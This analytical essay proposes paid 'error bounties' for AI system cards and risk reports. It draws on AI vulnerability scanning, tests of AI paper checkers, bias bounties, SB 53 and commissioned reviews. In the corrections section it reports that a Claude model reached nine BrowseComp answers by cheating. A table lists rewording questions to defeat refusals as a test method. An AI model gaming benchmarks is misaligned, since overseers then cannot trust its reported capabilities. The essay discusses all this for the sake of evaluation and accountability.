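Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in important software, shows how much faster vulnerabilities can be found than fixed. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over the previous eight weeks, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. Another 4,866 of the listed findings had reached maintainers but weren't marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

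On a dashboard with the same date, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched vulnerabilities out of 5,087 reported, which is still only about one in eight.

Many findings had not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. The security firms Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17% of the total. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service sends its findings straight to projects that sign up, so their maintainers have to judge them.

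On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from this service in one email. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another of Stenberg's posts. Three of the other four weren't bugs, and the patch suggested for the fourth would have created the fault it was meant to fix.

Of the 45 reports, 41 described real problems, but only five described the vulnerabilities they claimed to. At $100 a report, judging them cost $110 for each real problem or $900 for each vulnerability. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid, but it counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. An operator that quotes a value for *s* therefore has to define what counts as a right report. It also can't ignore these reports, because in September an Anthropic researcher using the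 same scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years.

Correcting a number in a model card is usually quicker than patching software, so the backlog in an error bounty would probably be reports waiting to be judged.

### How well AI finds errors in papers

Researchers describe a checker's accuracy by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of its flags that are real mistakes, which equals *s* in the formula if someone submits everything the checker flags. Recall is the share of real mistakes that the checker flags.

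Bianchi and colleagues judged that 83% of the mistakes their GPT-5 checker flagged were real. If judging each flagged mistake cost $100, that would be $120 per real mistake, or $367 for each one they considered substantive. However, they were assessing a tool they had built.

To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker caught 60% of them. It did best on mathematical mistakes, catching two thirds, and worst on wrong cross-references, catching 54%. It proposed correct fixes for about three quarters of the mistakes it caught.

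Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested a wider range of systems: models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two commercial review tools. Working with Anthropic's Claude, he planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A first set of errors proved too easy to catch, so he made new ones, some by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak cites a similar test by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, which covered eight subject areas. The best set-up in that test found 71.6% of the planted errors.

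All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about whether the authors had reported every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and kept the best, but no system flagged this. This weakness could matter in safety documents, where a developer may leave out how it ran a test. A checker might do better with a reporting standard to compare the document against, but Litvak didn't test that.

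He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, including those that caught the 71 planted errors. Some of the others were probably correct, since the original papers had faults too, but nobody checked. Finding each planted error cost about four cents, but paying a person $100 to judge each comment would have raised that to about $720.

Pooling the systems' comments makes this worse. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments, so finding the 22 errors that GPT-5.5 missed meant reading more than 3,000 extra comments, many of them presumably duplicates.

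These results are a rough guide. Another model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The planted errors may also differ from errors in real papers. OpenAI has released stronger models since he ran the test in March and June 2026.

### What is left to pay outsiders for

Checking a paper with GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents, so an operator could run several AI checkers on a system card for very little money before opening a bounty. Outsiders paid to run the same models would mostly submit duplicates. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained in May that researchers using AI were filling the project's security list with repeated reports.

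Outsiders may suspect an operator of falsely calling their report a duplicate to avoid paying. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that, for its ledger, the company publishes a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of a finding's details before revealing the finding. To prevent false claims of duplication, an operator could do this for every error its own checkers find, and withhold payment only for errors on that list.

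It could still pay outsiders to separate real errors from false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and caught seven planted errors. Suppose the other 44 comments are worthless, which is probably too harsh. Judging all 51 costs the operator $5,100. If an outsider submits only eight comments, including the seven good ones, judging costs $800. The operator saves $4,300 and could pay up to $614 for each of the seven errors without losing money. In general, if outsiders raise the share of right reports from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the most it should pay for the sorting is

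*R* = *J* × (1/*s*₀ − 1/*s*₁)

This works only if outsiders can sort comments for less than about $84 each, for instance because they know the subject or have written code that tests each comment. Ciolek proposed a similar change for software, arguing that bounties used to reward discovery because it was scarce, and that the valuable work now is to show that a bug matters and help fix it.

Outsiders can also do things that a checker can't do from the text alone. They can rerun a test, try to get better work out of the model, look through saved replies for ones the script misjudged, or notice a missing experiment. Most of the bounty money should probably go to this work. Some outsiders will also have different tools. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Refine.ink caught the most errors that other systems missed, although it cost about $50 a paper.

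### Letting data judge the entries

For some claims, a computer can do nearly all the judging. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), by Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, describes a bounty that works this way for models that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A finder submits a rule that picks out a group of people and a model that the finder thinks predicts better for that group. The operator tests both on data that finders haven't seen. If the improvement is large enough, the operator accepts the entry and starts using the finder's model for that group.

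Suppose the group makes up a share *μ* of the data and the finder's model lowers the error rate within it by *Δ*. Predictions for everyone else stay the same, so the overall error rate falls by *μΔ*. The operator accepts an entry only if this fall is at least a minimum, *ε*. The error rate can't go below zero, so if it starts at *E*,

number of accepted entries ≤ *E* / *ε*

Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of borrowers, and an entry must lower that rate by at least one percentage point to be accepted. A finder shows that for self-employed people, who make up a tenth of borrowers, the error rate can fall from 35% to 20%. This lowers the overall rate by 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points, so the entry passes. Because each accepted entry removes at least one of the original 20 points, the operator can accept at most 20 entries and, at $1,000 each, would pay at most $20,000. An accepted entry may make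 predictions worse for an earlier group that overlaps with the new one, so Globus-Harris and colleagues added a step that restores the better predictions.

Here *J* is only the cost of running the code, so many poor AI-written entries do little harm. Someone who submits many entries could still have one pass by luck. The minimum improvement makes this less likely, and the operator can use more held-out data if it expects many entries.

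Some safety claims would suit the same method.

| Safety claim | What the finder submits | What the operator measures on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| A filter catches 99% of harmful requests | A rule that picks out one kind of request, and a better filter for it | Errors by both filters, including harmless requests they block |
| A model refuses 95% of toxic questions | A method of rewording questions | The refusal rate after rewording |
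| A model can do no more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks | Better prompts or tools | The share of new tasks it completes |

The hacking example is the most useful, because people would otherwise argue at length over whether a developer had tested its model hard enough. If each entry had to beat the previous best by five percentage points, the operator would pay at most 16 times as the score rose from 20% to 100%. The operator would also need a supply of private tasks and enough computing power to run them.

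The method still depends on correct labels. If the held-out data has wrong answers, an entry can win by reproducing them, and a refusal test needs a reliable way to tell a refusal from an empty reply. People have to judge reports that a developer left out an important test, drew too strong a conclusion or described its training untruthfully, because these questions can't be settled with data.

### Filters for the other reports

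Asking people not to send AI-written reports doesn't work. Stenberg added a question about AI use to curl's form, and people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to LWN. He also banned some senders, but they could open new accounts.

A deposit can make wrong reports pay for their own judging. Each accepted report comes with an average of (1 − *s*)/*s* wrong ones. If the operator keeps a deposit of *J* for every wrong report, its judging cost per accepted error is

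*J*/*s* − *J*(1 − *s*)/*s* = *J*

If judging a report costs $100 (*J*) and reporters forfeit a $100 deposit when their reports are rejected, the operator pays a net $100 in judging costs per accepted error, whether half the reports are right or only one in fifty is. The operator saves less if it returns deposits for honest mistakes, as the bounty company Cantina does. The deposit shouldn't be more than *J*, or the operator would profit from every report it rejected.

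Reputation filters cost finders no money. GitHub (2026) now limits its public bounty to people with a minimum HackerOne "signal", a score based on the quality of their earlier reports. It also runs a better-paid programme for selected researchers and hopes to recruit them from the public one. But a strict reputation rule would exclude newcomers such as the top earner in the OLMo trial.

Operators can instead ask for proof that they can rerun. Google now favours short reports with a reproducible demonstration and gives extra consideration to suggested fixes, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). A demonstration is no longer a sign of careful work, because AI can produce one with "a prompt or two", as Stenberg notes, but it still makes a report faster to judge. If a finder submits a short script that recalculates a published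 percentage from the developer's data, the adjudicator can check it in minutes. Stenberg also wants a person to write each report's opening paragraph, because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines.

Since 26 October, curl has handled all but its most serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that others can help assess them. An error bounty could also handle most reports in public, because few of them would help an attacker.

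A panel is the most expensive filter and should see only reports that have passed a cheaper one. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are right, and a panel costs $300 a report. Sending everything to the panel costs $15,000 per accepted error. Now suppose an AI screen costs $1 a report and passes 90% of the right reports and 10% of the wrong ones. The panel sees 18 right reports and 98 wrong ones, and the total cost is

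1,000 × $1 + 116 × $300 = $35,800

or about $2,000 for each of the 18 accepted errors. But the screen has rejected two valid reports. If it has the same weakness as the systems in Litvak's test, those are likely to be about omissions. Finders could also run a similar model on their reports and reword them until they passed, which would make the screen less useful over time.

Those two finders need a way to appeal. The operator could charge $300 to put a rejected report before the panel and refund the fee if the finder wins. With a $2,500 reward, appealing is worthwhile for anyone with more than about an 11% chance of winning, so the fee would deter only people with very weak cases.

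Appeals also limit what an operator can ignore. The curl maintainers considered dismissing all minor vulnerabilities but decided they couldn't, because the public catalogue of security faults has its own appeals process. If they refused to list a genuine vulnerability, someone else could list it.

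## Who runs the scheme and how the record is corrected

A company that runs a bounty on its own system card writes the claims, judges the error reports and controls the document that would need correcting. An independent non-profit, a research funder or a regulator could run the bounty instead. Each would have different reasons to accept or reject a report and different ways of getting evidence.

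| Operator | Who pays | Who judges | Access it can secure | Effect of a confirmed error on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Its staff, or a panel it appoints | Everything, if it chooses | Better documents, but embarrassment |
| Independent non-profit | Donors | Its staff and outside experts | Public material, plus what developers agree to show | Proof that its work is useful, but perhaps less access later |
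| Research funder | The funder | Reviewers it appoints | Data from projects it funds | Fewer grants built on mistakes, but evidence that it paid for flawed work |
| Regulator | Taxpayers | Officials, with appeal to the courts | Whatever the law lets it demand | A case to enforce, but questions about its earlier oversight |

A developer can offer finders the best access, but it also has the strongest reason to reject their reports. In an invented example, an error carries a $2,500 reward, and confirming it brings a 1% chance of losing a $1 million contract. That is an expected loss of $10,000, four times the reward. The developer could pay the prize money into a separate, non-refundable fund before the bounty opens, so that rejecting reports would save it no prize money. It would still risk losing the contract, however, so only an outside panel would confirm an error that the company would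 rather deny.

A non-profit can stay financially independent of the companies it examines. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses the companies' models for free. But a company can stop sharing private evidence with it. A non-profit that checked only public documents wouldn't need anyone's permission, but it could pay only for errors that outsiders can prove. It would also have some reason to confirm too many errors, because donors want results.

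Research funders could make data sharing a condition of their grants, which would avoid the trouble ERROR has had with authors who don't reply. This would work for academic safety papers but not for research that companies fund themselves.

A regulator can demand documents that nobody else outside the company sees. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But if a regulator ran the bounty, companies would probably respond through their lawyers, and finders could wait a long time for a decision.

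### Notice and reply

Once an adjudicator confirms an error, the operator has to tell the author and allow time for a reply. In the invented example from the first section, the operator would send the developer the corrected refusal rate of 94.5%, the evidence and a deadline for replying.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how long this can take. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May, more than six weeks after the list. It published two versions, the first of which assesses the report as Anthropic wrote it. The updated version leaves out two problems that METR expected Anthropic to fix. One was the miscounted survey answer. The other was that the survey question allowed for only "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but Anthropic's report omitted the word "modest", which made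 the result sound slightly stronger. Because both versions are public, Anthropic gets credit for its corrections and readers can still see what was wrong.

OpenAI used a similar approach for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company had estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm, and asked outside assessors to criticise its method. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An error bounty could include the same kind of reply, but it would also need a time limit, since a developer could otherwise keep a wrong figure in place by continuing to discuss it.

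### Dated corrections and revised scores

Anthropic puts a dated change log at the front of its system cards. The entry of 6 March 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a good example to follow. Anthropic had improved its method for detecting cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and discovered nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. It marked them wrong and lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The entry gives the old score, the new score and the reason, so readers who quoted the old score know what to change.

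Anthropic revised this score with little work, by re-marking nine answers instead of running the test again. But it rechecked only the best-scoring of the single-agent set-ups. Any scores the card gives for the others may still count answers reached by cheating. An operator should ask the developer to list every figure the same fault could affect and to put a note beside any it hasn't rechecked.

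Other entries are less useful. Two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections. It also fixed "a minor error" in its description of another figure but didn't say what the error was, so a reader would need both versions of the card to find out. The same list includes a change to American spelling. The log would be easier to use if it put changes to results first.

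OpenAI's changes to its announcement of GPT-6 Astra were much harder to follow. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced them by comparing archived copies of the page.

| Figure | First copy, 3 September | After 5 p.m. that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
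| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In the first copy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about three times Astra's, and that evening it was nearly five times. By the next day, OpenAI had restored the original figures. It was also considering changing Sol's hacking score back to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

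OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate. Some changes favoured its rivals, including higher scores for two Claude models on a health test, so the changes don't show that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. But without a log, a reader who copied the 2% figure that evening had no way to learn that it was changed within about a day. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on such tests at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

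A finder would also have struggled to check the hallucination rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that OpenAI's system card didn't even include the number of questions.

### Telling people who relied on the claim

A correction log helps only people who return to the document. Regulators may have copied the old figure into a report, and customers may have used it to choose a model. Software bounties offer little help with reaching these people. Longpre and colleagues found that, by default, organisations don't share the reports of AI flaws they receive, so the finder has to contact everyone affected.

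An operator could give each claim in its scope a permanent number and let readers subscribe to changes. It could also search for documents that cite the claim and write to their authors. For a widely cited system card, this might take longer than judging the error report, so the operator would probably have to do it only for errors in the highest severity tier.

Scientists haven't solved this problem either. The US National Academies set up a committee to propose better standards for correcting scientific articles, including how to notify people. In November 2026 the Academies "temporarily paused" publication of the committee's report, according to the project page for *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*. Later that month, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline about a report on retractions, presumably the same one, that had come out again "after corrections".

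### When the model has been replaced

AI companies replace their models so quickly that many corrections will arrive late. By the time METR published its review of the risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic had published a system card for the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

A late correction still matters if a company relies on the old analysis for newer models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a new public model needs its own risk analysis between regular reports only if it is significantly more capable than every model Anthropic has already analysed. A slightly better model can therefore depend on an analysis of an older one, including any mistakes in it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as well as future models within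 a stated scope.

Companies also reuse their methods. The Mythos Preview card has its own section of internal survey results, so METR's advice on how to word such surveys was still useful after Opus 4.6 had been overtaken. Old scores remain in use because developers compare each new model with the last one. When OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, the change affected how much of an improvement Astra seemed to be.

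Few people will need the exact refusal rate of a model nobody can use any more. An operator could pay the full reward for faults in methods the developer still uses, and less for a wrong number that affects only a retired model.

### Legal duties and the cost of admitting a mistake

SB 53 forbids developers to make "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The ban also covers statements about whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety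 Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*.

Developers must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new model, and a system card can serve as that report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An error bounty on a system card may therefore reveal errors in a document the company is legally required to publish.

Many errors would still fall outside the ban, because catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The mislabelled GPT-5 chart on deception in coding tasks probably wouldn't qualify. The invented refusal rate for weapons requests might, although according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, there is an exception for information that people can already get elsewhere in a similar form.

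The penalty gives companies a reason to pay for accuracy before they publish. Suppose a developer thinks that a serious error in its card has a 5% chance of leading to a $1 million penalty. Finding the error in a draft is worth $50,000, or twenty rewards of $2,500. After publication, the same penalty can discourage honesty. If admitting the error would raise the chance of a penalty from 5% to 10%, the admission costs another $50,000 on average. (The chances are invented.)

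The exception for good faith reduces that drawback, because a prompt correction helps to show that the original mistake was honest. It also makes a finder's report legally important, because a company that keeps publishing a figure after receiving proof that it is wrong will struggle to claim good faith. This protects readers, but a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to invite such reports. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by promising not to penalise honest errors that a company corrects within a fixed time, much as safe harbour protects finders.

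One commenter on the same explanation of SB 53 argued that companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they have to publish the results of their risk assessments. They can still use vaguer wording, or remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

California also gave up a way of checking these statements when it amended the bill to remove independent audits, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The audits would have been required from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis from the California State Assembly.

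The reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act mainly concern events. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and Article 55 places a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A wrong percentage in a system card wouldn't trigger either duty by itself. But the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, so a company that repeated the percentage in response to an official request could be fined.

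Admissions also draw political criticism. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed three security incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained of unanswered questions and asked whether the company could confirm that there had been no other incidents. Companies that disclose less face fewer such questions. Disclosure can also earn trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading its August report, despite the failures in it, because the company didn't have to reveal so much.

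### The case for commissioned review

As an alternative to a bounty, a developer can give a named organisation private evidence and ask it to examine a risk report. The reviewer can do three things that a bounty hunter seldom can: begin with the claim that matters most, ask for whatever is missing, and criticise an argument even when no single sentence in it is false.

METR's review of the February report shows the advantages. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of AI progress and the full list of survey questions. METR learned from the questions that Anthropic had told employees the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and had asked them about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

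METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, but a model that ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction could still enormously speed up research and the risks that come with it. A finder couldn't have proved this by supplying a corrected number. METR rated each problem as minor, significant or critical, much as a scheme with severity tiers would, and found no critical ones. It also suggested remedies, such as letting employees answer that the chance was below 1%.

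Payment needn't bias such a review. METR took no money from Anthropic. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. The payment therefore works like a base fee, but assessors may still hope for more work from the same company.

Control over publication is a bigger problem. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and "factual accuracy", so it can object to a finding that OpenAI got something wrong. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, reviewers must keep confidential details secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This is an improvement on the veto Anthropic held over METR's review. The policy also excludes reviewers with a financial stake in the company.

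Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. Its own leaders decide whether those conditions apply. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust didn't request one for the August risk report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI argues that the reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

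Commissioned reviewers can also miss a serious error because nobody asked them to look where it is. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged messages.

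Anthropic overlooked these platforms in its February report and rated the risk as very low. In August it raised its February rating to low. A model it used to search the exchanges had flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its privileged access didn't help. A public bounty on the report's text would probably have missed the problem too. But thousands of contractors could talk freely to models that lacked the filters, and one of them might have noticed the problem if a bounty had been open to them. That April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use.

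Under the July policy, a full review has to cover every section, though Anthropic can divide them among several reviewers. Such a review would take a lot of expert time. METR's review of a single section took two months from its first documents to publication, and Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months.

### Paying whistleblowers

Employees can see evidence that bounty hunters and most reviewers cannot, and US financial regulators already pay for such information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives people 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, including in cases where a company misled its investors.

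SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, covered employees can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. California's maximum penalty for one violation would be too small to qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require a penalty of more than $1 million. Without that threshold, the SEC's rates would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000.

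Awards of that size could persuade someone to risk a career, which a $2,500 bounty can't. They also avoid part of the planted-error problem, since an employee who causes a violation risks punishment. But they depend on a penalty, so an employee who reported an honest mistake, such as the faulty reward system that exposed Claude's reasoning during training, would probably earn nothing. An employee could report anonymously within Anthropic that the company had breached its safety policy, but the policy doesn't mention a reward.
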